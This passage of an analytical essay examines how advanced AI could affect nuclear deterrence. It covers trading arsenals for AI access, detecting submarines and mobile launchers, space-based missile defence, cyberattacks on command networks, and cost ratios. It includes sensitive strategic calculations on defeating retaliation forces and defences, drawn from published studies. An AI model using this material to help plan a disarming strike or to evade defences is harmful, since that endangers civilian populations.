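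By June 2026, Amodei had specified the membership terms in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment, spread AI's economic benefits among themselves and defend one another. They would have to reject AI-powered repression but would otherwise govern themselves. "Less naturally aligned" countries could join if they met the standards, and the coalition would make the disadvantages of staying out clear. Amodei also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that the export controls hold back.

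In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark argues that the whole strategy is against American security interests, largely because nobody yet knows how to control the AGI that the winner would build. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects that a governance system that shuts out much of the world will struggle with verification and legitimacy. A nuclear bargain would need both, and Russia is unlikely to trust inspectors from a coalition formed to outcompete it.

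In a narrower proposal, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommends giving "swing states" access to useful AI applications so that they will choose the United States as a partner and feel less need for advanced computing of their own. The report does not connect this to arms control, but it describes the kind of dependence that a disarming state would have to think about.

### How much growth an arsenal is worth

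Suppose a state would give up as much as 20 per cent of its national income every year to keep its nuclear arsenal. A supplier offers it AI that would make its income grow faster, by a fraction x each year, than it otherwise would. After t years, the state's income would be (1 + x)^t times what it would have been without the AI.

If every year counts equally, an arsenal worth 20 per cent of income a year is worth 20 × 0.2, or 4 years' income, over 20 years. The offer matches this when extra growth, x, is about 1.7 per cent a year, because the yearly gains, (1 + x)^t − 1, then add up to 4 over the same period. For an arsenal worth 5 per cent of income a year, extra growth of half a per cent a year is enough.

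These figures are low compared with what Amodei thinks possible. His "dream scenario" for developing countries is growth of 20 per cent a year, half from AI-assisted economic decisions and half from the natural spread of new technology. Only the first half could easily be part of a bargain, because the second would come anyway. Extra growth of 10 per cent a year for 20 years would compensate a state for giving up an arsenal it valued at twice its national income.

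The sums are far larger than any in the historical record. Five per cent of Russia's present national income is about $100 billion a year, whereas the uranium purchase was worth about $600 million a year. If AI did produce growth on this scale, the supplier could make an offer that no government could have made in 1994.

But with extra growth of 1.7 per cent a year, the state's income would not be 20 per cent higher than it would have been without the deal until the eleventh year. A state that dismantled its weapons at the start would be worse off for a decade. It would do better to give them up in stages as the growth appeared, which would also let it stop disarming if the supplier stopped delivering.

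### If the supplier can cut access

Now suppose the supplier may cut off access to its AI. If it does, the state's income falls back to its old path, because its economy depended on AI it could not run itself, and the state no longer has its weapons. If the chance of a cut-off is h each year, the probability that the state still has access in year t is (1 − h)^t, and each year's gain has to be multiplied by that probability.

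| Yearly value of the arsenal | Extra growth needed if access is secure | With a 10% yearly chance of cut-off | With a 30% yearly chance of cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of income | 0.5% | 1.6% | 10% |
| 20% of income | 1.7% | 5.3% | 24% |
| 50% of income | 3.7% | 9.9% | 36% |

*Invented valuations, calculated over 20 years without discounting.*

A 30 per cent yearly risk of losing access means access lasts about three years on average, roughly as long as the Iran agreement lasted before the United States withdrew. At that risk, even an extra 10 per cent a year would barely compensate for an arsenal worth 5 per cent of income. At a 10 per cent yearly risk, it would just compensate for an arsenal worth half of income. The supplier's trustworthiness can therefore matter as much as the power of its technology.

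Suppliers already restrict access for political reasons. Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee that in September 2025 Anthropic had barred the use of its models in regions such as China, and by companies anywhere that are controlled by owners in those regions. The company presented this as its own responsibility to national security. A state that traded weapons for AI might therefore have to trust a firm as well as a government, and both could face pressure to use the threat of a cut-off to press a second demand.

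The state would be much safer with benefits that are hard to take back, such as a drug formula or a better crop, than with a subscription to a model in a foreign data centre, which can end within hours. Suppose a cut-off ended the extra growth but left the state with the income it had already gained, because it owned the factories, medicines and know-how. At a 30 per cent yearly risk of a cut-off, the growth needed to match an arsenal worth 20 per cent of income would then fall from 24 per cent to about 8 per cent.

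The supplier could go further and put the data centres on the other state's territory. Amodei notes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a host government could seize such centres and use the AI for its own ends. That possibility would worry the supplier but reassure the state giving up its weapons. A seized data centre might also help the state design new weapons or hide old ones, much as India got plutonium from its reactor. The protection would be temporary, though, because the chips would age and the models would fall behind.

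### Who would accept

China is a poor candidate for such an offer. Amodei himself thinks that export controls can slow China down by a few years at most, after which it will make its own advanced chips. If AI added 10 percentage points to annual growth and China would get it three years later anyway, accepting the offer would leave its income about a third higher than refusing. That is a great deal of money, but China would be giving up weapons permanently to get AI three years sooner. It could also wait to see whether Washington relaxed the controls as part of an ordinary trade deal.

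Countries with little AI of their own, such as North Korea and Pakistan, would have more to gain. They would also depend more on the supplier. North Korea's rulers have spent three decades studying what happened to others who agreed to give up nuclear weapons.

Both calculations treat the state as one person, but the leader who signs may care more about staying in power than about national income. *Machines of Loving Grace* imagines AI tools that dictators cannot block and that help dissidents organise against them. The commentary *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* says this implies that AI's benefits would tempt autocracies to stop competing, and that the same technology would then defeat their censorship. Many of their citizens might welcome this, but a ruler who gave up his weapons for these benefits would risk being overthrown, as Gaddafi was.

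An offer to an autocracy would probably have to leave its political system alone, which means dropping a condition that Amodei considers essential. His more recent proposals to China are more modest. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) suggests that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments on the speed of AI development, if they can verify compliance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he describes this as cooperation on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", so the offer would not include the chips that China most wants.

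## Technical studies of hidden forces: submarines and mobile missiles

If a nuclear-armed state will not trade its weapons away, a rival with better AI might try to find and destroy them. Mobile weapons are the main obstacle, because missiles are now accurate enough to hit silos. In a Belfer Center brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. The brief summarises their article *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), which used geospatial analysis and unclassified models.

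If each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, firing two at each of 200 silos would leave about two silos intact on average, assuming independent failures and no launch on warning. Submarines at sea and dispersed mobile launchers would survive this attack. Lieber and Press think better sensors are now making these forces more vulnerable too. If they are right, a disarming first strike becomes much more plausible.

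### The Cold War precedent

The US Navy tracked Soviet missile submarines in the late 1960s and 1970s, when the short range of their missiles forced them to come close to the United States. Many passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the Americans had laid microphones on the seabed. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, explains that sound can travel hundreds of miles at certain depths, trapped between warm water above and dense water below. The microphones gave a submarine's rough position, and aircraft and attack submarines then found and followed it.

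Longer-range missiles later let Soviet submarines stay in "bastions", defended waters near home. American submarines followed them there, and the United States tapped Soviet naval cables. A former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". In "Stalking the Secure Second Strike" (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green used this record to argue that scholars had exaggerated how hard it is to track submarines and mobile missiles.

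The advantage depended on noisy Soviet submarines, and it faded. In 2018 a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress that Chinese missile submarines were no longer loud enough for the United States to be sure of finding them in a crisis. Submarines are now so quiet that they sometimes collide, as British and French submarines did in the Atlantic in 2009.

### Why submarines are hard to find

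Because seawater blocks radar, a radar satellite can only look for traces of a submarine on the surface. Sound travels much further through water, but the ocean distorts it. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) reviews the physics. In parts of the South China Sea, a small change in direction can weaken a sound by an extra 20 to 30 decibels, a factor of 100 to 1,000. Background noise in the sea's deep centre can vary a hundredfold between winter and summer.

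Passive sonar, which only listens, therefore has a very uncertain range. Stefanick cites Chinese estimates for the Miyako Strait, a passage 250 kilometres wide between Japanese islands. A large American array on the seabed might detect a slow submarine there at 5 to 63 kilometres, and an array towed by a ship at 1 to 6 kilometres. Active sonar sends out a pulse and picks up the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine, but the submarine can usually detect the pulse from much further away and avoid the sonar.

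A detection program repeatedly classifies faint signals as submarines or noise. Making it more sensitive reduces missed submarines but increases false alarms. At a million decisions an hour, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would produce 240 false contacts a day. A tracking program then has to group the contacts that belong to the same moving object. Stefanick points out that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking programs can lose their targets even with unlimited computing power.

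The search area is also enormous. A hundred hunters, each travelling at 10 kilometres an hour and detecting any submarine within 10 kilometres on either side, would take about three weeks to cover 10 million square kilometres once. But a submarine can move into water they have already searched. By Stefanick's rule for random searches, reaching a 95 per cent chance of finding it would take about three times as long, or nine weeks. American submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometres. In a bastion of 1 million square kilometres, the same hunters would reach that chance in about six days if the defender did not interfere.

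### What AI could add

AI can help most by picking out weak patterns in noisy sonar recordings and by combining evidence from different sensors. If two independent sensors each give a false alarm once in 1,000 tries, requiring both to agree cuts the rate to one in a million. But if each detects a real submarine 80 per cent of the time, both will detect it only 64 per cent of the time. Better software can weigh the evidence more effectively than this rule does, but it still needs two sensors within range of the same submarine.

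Most alternatives to sonar are limited by their short range. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and Stefanick gives a detection range of about one kilometre. Some developers of quantum sensors claim a range of six kilometres. Because the disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, detecting it from six times as far away requires a sensor 216 times as sensitive. Such a sensor would also pick up cheap magnetic decoys. Electric fields are detectable only within tens of metres.

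Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reviewed the main technologies proposed for detecting submarines and found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection. He considers a threat to missile submarines (SSBNs, in US Navy terminology) in the coming decades "highly unlikely". An earlier seminar version, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, describes his order-of-magnitude calculations for quantum sensors, satellites, lasers, acoustic sensors and AI. Satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond what he thought plausible. His evidence on AI comes from unclassified research, so a navy could have better software than he knew about.

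### Testing the case for satellites and drones

Pimpale makes the most detailed recent argument that AI could expose submarines. He accepts that no single method would be enough, so his plan combines radar satellites that look for wakes, laser satellites that look beneath the surface, and underwater drones that follow whatever the satellites find. He thinks a leading state could build this network in two to four years if AI did most of the design and engineering. His analysis is qualitative, so it does not calculate how many submarines the network would find.

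The radar method relies on the pattern that a moving submarine can leave on the surface. But in Chinese simulations that Stefanick quotes, the chance of detection drops dramatically when the submarine is slow or deep, or the wind is strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually both slow and deep. Stefanick knows of no evidence that satellite radar can find them reliably without too many false alarms. Pimpale acknowledges that neither radar nor lasers work through sea ice.

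His claim about lasers is harder to accept. He writes that lidar, which times reflected laser pulses, can detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface and that China is trying to extend this to 500 metres. Optics & Photonics News' *Seeing What's Up Down Below* gives a few tens of metres as the working depth for mapping the seabed with airborne lidar. Detecting a large submarine may be easier than making a map, but the light still has to travel down and back. If clear ocean water halves the light every 20 metres, a pulse returning from 200 metres is about 30,000 times weaker than one returning from 50 metres.

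Clouds also block lasers, though Pimpale suggests that an attacker could wait for a clear day. If cloud covers each submarine half the time, independently, all ten submarines in a fleet would be under clear sky in only one of 1,024 attempts, and all four in a smaller fleet in one of 16. Waiting might work against a few submarines in one small sea, where the whole sky can clear at once, but it is a poor plan against a fleet spread over two oceans.

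The drones would have to follow each submarine until the attack. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not its distance, so a single drone has to manoeuvre around its target to locate it, which takes more speed and agility than the target has. A group of drones could compare directions instead, but the signals they exchange might reveal their position. AI could solve much of the navigation problem, but it would not give a small drone a submarine's endurance. Pimpale suggests a miniature nuclear power source, which would also have to be developed.

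His most speculative idea is to detect neutrinos, particles that reactors emit and no shielding can stop. He is encouraged by a recent experiment that detected them with a target of only three kilograms, but that detector stood about 20 metres from the core of a commercial power station. At 100 kilometres, the neutrinos from the same reactor would be spread 25 million times more thinly. Pimpale also proposes quantum effects that might make detectors far more sensitive, though he says nobody knows whether these effects are physically possible.

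These checks weaken his argument most for the deep ocean, where American, British and French submarines patrol. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), a published exchange with Lieber and Press, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas similarly objected that the pair's earlier work gave no technically valid basis for thinking American submarines vulnerable. Chinese and Russian submarines in shallow seas are easier to detect from above, but they have more protection.

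### Hunting in defended waters

Stefanick treats a hunter's search for a submarine in a bastion and the defender's search for the hunter as two random searches going on at once. Suppose the hunter would take 20 days on average to find a submarine, and the defender's sensors would take 5 days on average to find the hunter. The defender would then find the hunter first 80 per cent of the time. If ten hunters each faced those odds independently, the chance that all ten would find a submarine before being detected would be about one in ten million.

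Adding sensors improves the defender's odds further, and sensors close to home are easy to supply and repair. The defender can use noisy active sonar freely because it does not need to stay hidden. A missile submarine can also lead a suspected follower past friendly sensors, a tactic that Cold War analysts called "delousing". Russia has designed a drone, the Surrogat, to imitate a submarine and draw hunters away. It has an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres, but whether it works is unknown.

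In a 2023 study for the Hudson Institute, Clark and Walton recommend that the US submarine force rely more on jamming and deception, because silence alone may no longer protect it near an enemy's coast. Their recommendations could also help the attacker, since jamming and drones might blind the sensors that guard a bastion.

Stefanick concludes that new technology will probably protect missile submarines more than it threatens them for at least 20 years. But he assumes that sensors and data processing will improve roughly in parallel in America, China and Russia. An AI lead would make that assumption false. Pimpale's best argument is that a state several years ahead could keep replacing its sensors while its rival was still countering the previous ones. The lead would speed up work on drones, software and satellites, but it would not change the clarity of seawater or the noise in the ocean.

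### Finding mobile launchers

A missile truck is much easier to detect than a submarine because it drives on the surface and radar can find it through cloud, but an attacker still has to find the right truck and keep following it. In the 1991 Gulf War, according to Breaking Defense, the American-led coalition diverted hundreds of sorties to a largely fruitless hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud missiles. Russia and China keep their long-range launchers in known garrisons in peacetime, so an attacker that achieved complete surprise might not have to search at all, but in a crisis the launchers would move onto the roads.

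How closely an attacker can follow a launcher depends on how often a satellite passes over it. Pimpale puts the current interval between radar satellite passes at about 30 minutes.

| Time since the last sighting | Distance a launcher can drive | Area it could be in |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 sq km |
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 sq km |
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 sq km |
| 1 minute | 0.7 km | 1.4 sq km |

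*Calculated for a launcher that travels at 40 km/h and can go in any direction. Real roads would narrow the area.*

The interval has to include the attacking missile's flight time. Even if satellites watched a launcher continuously, it could drive 20 kilometres while a land-based missile crossed the ocean. The attacker would need to fire from much closer or send the missile new coordinates during its flight.

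Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American radar system could track China's DF-31 missiles continuously. He also warned that the missiles might not survive a nuclear attack because the United States had so many warheads. Satellites have since become cheaper and more numerous. Pimpale thinks a constellation that could follow trucks across a whole country is already feasible, and the United States plans to launch the first satellites of such a system in 2028.

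AI might make the biggest difference in identifying targets. RAND's *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* describes an older scheme that used radar on a drone to find everything moving, software to discard civilian vehicles, and a second kind of radar to image the rest. Suppose a country has 100 launchers among a million other heavy vehicles. Software that recognises 99 per cent of the launchers and mistakes one ordinary vehicle in 1,000 for a launcher would flag 99 real targets and 1,000 false ones. If better AI cut the false-alarm rate to one in 100,000, only ten false targets would remain.

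Radar satellites could also lose track of a mobile launcher when it stops. The *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example*, which the Stanton Foundation offers as a model for applicants, notes that one mode of space radar detects only moving targets and another has a narrow field of view, so the satellites would have to switch modes at the right moment. The proposal argues that analysts who overlook such limits have overestimated what sensors can do, though it was written to justify a study rather than to report one.

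### Nets, tunnels and decoys

The country that owns the launchers has several cheap countermeasures. If few satellites are overhead, crews can stay under shelter during each pass and drive between passes. They can also use mountain valleys, which side-looking radar may miss, or jam the radar. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar just as the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves. Pimpale, who draws on MacDonald's 2025 study *Tracking Mobile Missiles*, thinks a defender could put such measures in place within months.

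Pimpale then follows the contest through several more rounds. Cameras can see through the mesh on a clear day, so the defender covers it with cloth. Lasers might detect engine exhaust leaking from the tunnel, so the defender seals it or switches to electric vehicles. Each step costs more. By the end, the defender has swapped a cheap force that could go anywhere for an expensive one confined to tunnels, which he regards as a large part of what the attacker wanted.

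The confined force could still be very hard to destroy. In the late 1970s the United States planned to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, so an attacker would have had to hit every shelter to be sure of destroying the missiles. That would have taken more than twice as many warheads as any state has deployed today. The scheme was costly and unpopular, and Washington dropped it. To protect the missiles, the United States would only have had to keep the attacker from learning which shelters held them, which would not have required better AI than the attacker's.

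Software may mistake an ordinary truck for a missile launcher. Decoys are designed to cause the same mistake by copying the features that the software uses to identify launchers. Five convincing decoys for each of 100 launchers would give an attacker 600 targets. The defender has to staff and drive the decoys too, or an observer will notice that they behave differently.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks this side of the contest has had too little attention. In 2018, he and Andrew Lohn reported on workshops about AI and nuclear war. Some participants expected AI to make hidden launchers easier to find, some doubted it would ever be good enough, and others thought an enemy would fool it by tampering with its data. The report records opinions from before modern language models.

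In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Geist argues that AI can help the hider at least as much as the seeker. Recognition software can also show a launcher's owner which features to disguise, and a planner can use AI to coordinate thousands of false signals. A state that lagged in AI would do this less well, but it would only have to make the attacker doubt the target list, while the attacker would have to get nearly every entry right.

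### The chance of destroying them all

By the calculation used earlier for launchers, an attacker with an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines has about a 60 per cent chance of destroying them all. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying the whole fleet, the attacker would need a 99.5 per cent chance against each submarine.

In practice the same satellites, software and communications would support every attempt, and the resulting correlation can raise the figure or lower it.

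| Assumption | Chance that all ten are destroyed | Chance that five or more survive |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent attempts at 95% | 60% | Under 0.01% |
| A 4% chance of a shared flaw that saves all ten; otherwise about 99% each | 86% | 4% |
| All ten attempts succeed or fail together | 95% | 5% |
| A 10% chance of a shared flaw the attacker has not counted; otherwise 95% each | 54% | 10% |
| The first attack warns the other nine, and the chance against each falls to 80% | 13% | 2% |

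*Invented probabilities. In the first three rows, each submarine has the same overall 95% chance of being destroyed.*

The first three rows show that an attacker with a fixed 95 per cent chance of success against each submarine should prefer correlated attempts. Correlation makes complete success more likely, but it also raises the risk of a disastrous failure in which most of the fleet survives. The fourth row is more worrying for an attacker, because an undetected flaw makes the true odds worse than the estimate. The last row shows why the attacks would have to be nearly simultaneous.

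The attacker would have a 95 per cent chance of destroying Britain's one submarine at sea. A fleet with two at sea would lose both about 90 per cent of the time. These states rely almost entirely on each submarine being hard to find.

Sensor studies cannot show how small a chance of retaliation is enough to deter. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes an optimistic school of thought, which holds that even a vulnerable arsenal deters well.

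### A temporary window or a lasting loss

A state loses concealment permanently only if it has no affordable way to hide its forces again. Otherwise its exposure is temporary, like the window Winter-Levy described, and ends when its response is ready. American tracking of Soviet submarines opened one such window, which lasted for years before quieter submarines and better-defended waters narrowed it. There is no public record of Washington using it to demand Soviet disarmament, and the Soviet Union had many land-based missiles throughout.

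Pimpale estimates that a submarine-tracking network would take two to four years to build and that a new class of submarine would take at least five to seven, even with very advanced AI. By these estimates, if both projects began together, the defender would be exposed for one to five years. If the defender learned of the network only when it was complete, it would be exposed for the full five to seven years. Decoys, jamming and new patrol areas could shorten that period, since none of them requires a new submarine.

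Mobile launchers could be vulnerable for a much shorter time. Nets and decoys take months to deploy, and a constellation of radar satellites is hard to hide during launch. A government would be exposed mainly if it failed to notice the danger or delayed paying for countermeasures. Pimpale raises the possibility of hiding the radars on civilian communications satellites, but doubts that this would stay secret.

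If a state becomes better at finding its rival's submarines, it also gives that rival a reason to refuse smaller concessions, such as a partial cut it might otherwise have accepted. Lieber and Press warn in their brief that cutting arsenals leaves an attacker with fewer targets just as its ability to find them is improving, and they expect states that lag in technology to resist further cuts. In the example above, halving a fleet from ten submarines to five would raise the attacker's chance of destroying all of it from 60 to 77 per cent. If the attacker's chance against each submarine were only 10 per cent, the same cut would make almost no difference, because the attacker would still have only one chance in 100,000 of destroying the whole fleet.

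## Technical studies of missile defence, command networks and production costs

A first strike that missed a few submarines or launchers could still disarm a state if the attacker shot down the missiles they fired, or kept the order to fire from reaching them. Missile defence requires building and deploying thousands of machines before the attack. A cyberattack on a command network requires very little hardware, so a sudden advance in AI would help the attacker sooner there, but the attacker would be far less sure that it would work.

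### Three chances to hit a missile

A long-range missile flies for about half an hour. In the boost phase, its engines burn for three to five minutes, and it is bright, fragile and still carrying all its warheads. In midcourse, the warheads coast through space for about 20 minutes. In the terminal phase, which lasts a minute or so, they re-enter the atmosphere. Air slows light decoys more than heavy warheads, which makes the warheads easier to identify. But a terminal interceptor has so little time that it can protect only a small area, such as a city or an airfield.

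The United States relies mainly on midcourse interception, with 44 ground-based interceptors. Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If those chances were independent and five warheads survived a first strike, the defence could fire at least eight interceptors at each warhead and would have about a 99 per cent chance of stopping all five. If each warhead travelled with nine convincing decoys, however, the defence would have 44 interceptors for 50 objects, and its chance of stopping all five warheads would fall below 3 per cent.

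Decoys work because there is no air in space to slow them, so a balloon follows the same path as a warhead. The attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon. The physicist Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists consider this problem unsolved in *Golden Dome* (2025). Lamb chaired and Grego co-chaired an American Physical Society (APS) study group on missile defence. The group expected the midcourse system to remain unreliable for 15 years against all but the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles.

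AI could help tell warheads from decoys by combining radar and infrared measurements to spot small differences in how objects wobble or cool. But faster software cannot make up for missing information about which differences matter, and a state has no reason to show a rival its decoys before a war. If the state makes every object look slightly different, including the warheads, there may be no pattern to learn.

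Hitting a missile during its boost phase avoids most decoys. Lamb and Grego estimate that an interceptor would have only about 100 to 200 seconds to reach it. Interceptors on ships or land bases might be close enough to North Korea, but Russian and Chinese silos are so deep inland that interceptors would have to be in orbit.

### Why a defence in space needs so many satellites

Satellites in low orbit cannot hover over a launch site, and most of them are on the wrong side of the world at any given moment. Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculate how many a defence would need, using a model from 1990. Their method amounts to this formula:

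S = 4NR² sin L/(r + vt)²

S is the number of interceptors, N the number of missiles launched together, R the Earth's radius, L the northernmost latitude covered, and r the radius of the launch area. An interceptor travels at speed v for t seconds, where t is the missile's burn time minus the "release time", the time the defence takes to detect the launch, identify it and fire.

China's densest silo field has 110 silos within about 25 kilometres of its centre. If its missiles burn for 190 seconds, interceptors that travel at 4 kilometres a second after a 30-second release time can travel 640 kilometres before the burn ends. The defence then needs 27,319 interceptors in orbit to have one within range of each missile, and twice as many to take two shots.

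| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed with a 45-second release time | With 30 seconds | With 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 North Korean missiles with a hypothetical 100-second burn | 9,141 | 5,646 | 3,830 |
| 110 Chinese silo missiles, 190-second burn | 33,007 | 27,319 | 22,985 |
| 34 heavy Russian missiles, 245-second burn | 2,906 | 2,646 | 2,420 |

*From Lair and colleagues, for interceptors that travel at 4 km/s. The Russian row allows a further 100 seconds after the engines stop, by which time most of the warheads may have separated.*

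Automation could shorten the release time. Cutting it from 45 seconds to 15 reduces the force needed against the Chinese field by 30 per cent and against the North Korean missiles by 58 per cent. But Lair and colleagues point out that a 15-second release leaves almost no time for a human decision, and that the system might fire at a peaceful space launch.

The attacker chooses how long its missiles burn, and a shorter burn means the defender needs more interceptors. If China replaced its missiles with ones that burned for 100 seconds, the formula would give about 130,000 interceptors at the 30-second release time instead of 27,319. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that such a missile need be only 5 per cent heavier. An attacker can also give each warhead its own small rocket, so that one hit after the main engines stop no longer destroys them all, launch cheap unarmed rockets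 to use up the interceptors, or shoot at the satellites. A 1990 study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that small anti-satellite weapons had a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended interceptors, although the weapons that Russia and China have tested since are probably much more expensive than those in the study.

Launching many missiles at once from one area, known as saturation, is effective because the defence needs more interceptors overhead for each extra missile. Estimates of the constellation needed to stop ten missiles vary widely. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) uses 7,800 interceptors, the defence analyst Todd Harrison estimates about 9,500, according to The Cipher Brief, and the APS study estimates about 40,000 for fast-burning missiles. The estimates depend heavily on burn and release times, and Lair and colleagues suspect that CBO assumed a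 release time of around 15 seconds.

### What Golden Dome would cost

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national shield, now called Golden Dome, against missiles from any country. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system broadly matching his order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with space-based interceptors accounting for 60 per cent. Defense One (2026) reports that CBO's figure falls to $448 billion without the interceptors in space.

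The satellites are a recurring expense because thin air at their altitude drags them down after about five years. Keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years takes roughly 30,000 satellites. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* also quotes CBO's warning that Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system with the forces they already have.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts its cost at about $185 billion through 2035 and says outside estimates describe a larger system than the one he is planning. MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years* quotes him as unsure whether boost-phase interception can work affordably at scale. He says the United States will not produce it if it cannot. The first stage, due by 2028, is much more modest than Trump's order. It is meant to deter an attack by a "rogue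 nation" or a strike aimed at killing America's leaders, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*.

In Pimpale's scenario, the shield would have to stop only the missiles that survive a first strike, which is the best argument for treating missile defence as a serious threat to deterrence. But the surviving missiles could be launched close together, which would make them harder to stop. A modern Russian missile submarine carries 16 missiles and can fire them from one spot in quick succession, while CBO's constellation could engage ten at a time.

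Defences also affect how many weapons a state can safely give up. Suppose a state expects only a tenth of its missiles to survive an attack and wants ten to reach their targets. It needs 100 missiles if its rival has no defence, but 200 if the rival can stop ten. A cap of 150 that would be acceptable without the rival's defence would be dangerous with it. Lamb and Grego expect Golden Dome to discourage reductions and encourage new ways of delivering weapons.

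### Weapons that avoid the shield

Russia has been developing one such weapon, a very large nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon. Russia says it can carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. President Vladimir Putin announced it in 2018 and said in October 2025 that a submarine had launched one and its reactor had started. There is little independent evidence of how well it works. It would take days to reach the United States, so it is too slow for a surprise attack on missile silos but could still be used to retaliate.

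A shield against ballistic missiles would not stop Poseidon, nor would it stop bombers or low-flying cruise missiles that got past air defences. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay on AI and deterrence, adds smuggled weapons to this list, as Fearon did. A state with a large AI lead might build underwater drones to guard its harbours and better sensors to search its cargo, but each route would need its own defence, and the target would need only one route to work.

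### Why attacks on command networks are so uncertain

If the attacker could stop the order to retaliate from arriving, it would not have to find or shoot down any weapons. It would have to block every path the order could take, at the same moment, in networks that their owners keep secret. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is nearly impossible or whether one overlooked flaw would be enough, and the attacker might not know either.

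AI's general ability to break into computers has clearly grown. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated networks, where a model has to get from an initial foothold to a protected target. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get all the way through one of the institute's simulated company networks, though it failed in most attempts. In September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework reserved that level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

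These results are a poor measure of the danger to nuclear command. The test ranges imitated ordinary company networks and had no human defenders. Nuclear command systems are largely separate from the internet, and some run on old or specially built equipment that no outside tester can obtain. They also have backups that work in different ways, including radio, satellites and command aircraft. A disarming attack would have to cut off every channel for sending orders, whereas a model that breaks into 90 per cent of test networks has shown only that it can find one way into a network.

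Disconnecting a network from the internet does not guarantee its security. Stuxnet reached isolated Iranian equipment, and every military network depends on outside suppliers and maintenance. A model much better than today's might find flaws that human experts have missed for decades. The evaluations do not show that nuclear networks are secure, because the public evidence does not cover those networks.

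Fearon's point that an attacker cannot rehearse a disarming strike applies to cyberattacks too, since a trial on the real network might expose the flaw the attack relies on or look like the start of a war. Testing on a copy would show only that the attack worked on the copy. Routine maintenance might also close the flaw without the attacker noticing. If the chance of this is 5 per cent each month, the flaw has a 54 per cent chance of remaining after a year. If the plan depends on five separate flaws, the chance that all five remain is about 5 per cent.

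Pimpale thinks attackers are unlikely to take over warning systems outright. He expects AI to be more useful for confusing or delaying those systems, or for making leaders doubt what they see. A short delay could matter a lot to a state that depends on launch on warning, since missiles fired from a nearby submarine can arrive in about ten minutes. It would matter less to a state with submarines at sea, which can wait to retaliate. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly predicts that an attack on command networks would give the attacker minutes or hours in which to hunt the remaining weapons.

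### Retaliation without a leader

Some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders and communications. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often described as a "dead hand". Its sensors monitored the country for signs of a nuclear attack. If the leadership had activated the system and then stopped communicating, a small crew in a protected bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast the order to fire as they flew over Russia. According to most accounts, humans made the final decision. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system still existed, but its present condition is unknown.

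Britain's arrangement is much simpler. Each new prime minister handwrites a letter to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines. The commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. In it, the prime minister may order retaliation, forbid it, or leave the choice to the commander. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

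No cyberattack can change a letter that is already in a submarine's safe. An attacker that had cut every link between London and the submarine would still have to guess what the prime minister wrote. If it put the chance of retaliation at 50 per cent, then by Tan's formula an attack would make sense only if victory were worth more to it than the damage retaliation would do.

These fallbacks also make it dangerous for an attacker to cut a government's links to its forces. A government that can still talk to its forces can surrender or order them to hold fire. Once the links are cut, the remaining commanders may assume the worst, and nobody on their side can accept terms. This is another reason why access to a command network is more useful for a surprise attack than for backing up a demand.

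### Could AI make defence cheaper than attack?

The cost-exchange ratio is the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends on additional weapons. In Pimpale's example, a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so 100 new missiles cost their owner $100 million and the defender $1 billion. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the defender would spend $10 million, and the state adding missiles would run out of money first.

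Pimpale predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could reduce the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, but his example requires a factor of 100. A tenfold reduction would lower the cost of the interceptor from $10 million to $1 million, the same as the missile. This would help the defender considerably, but it would not invert the original ten-to-one cost ratio.

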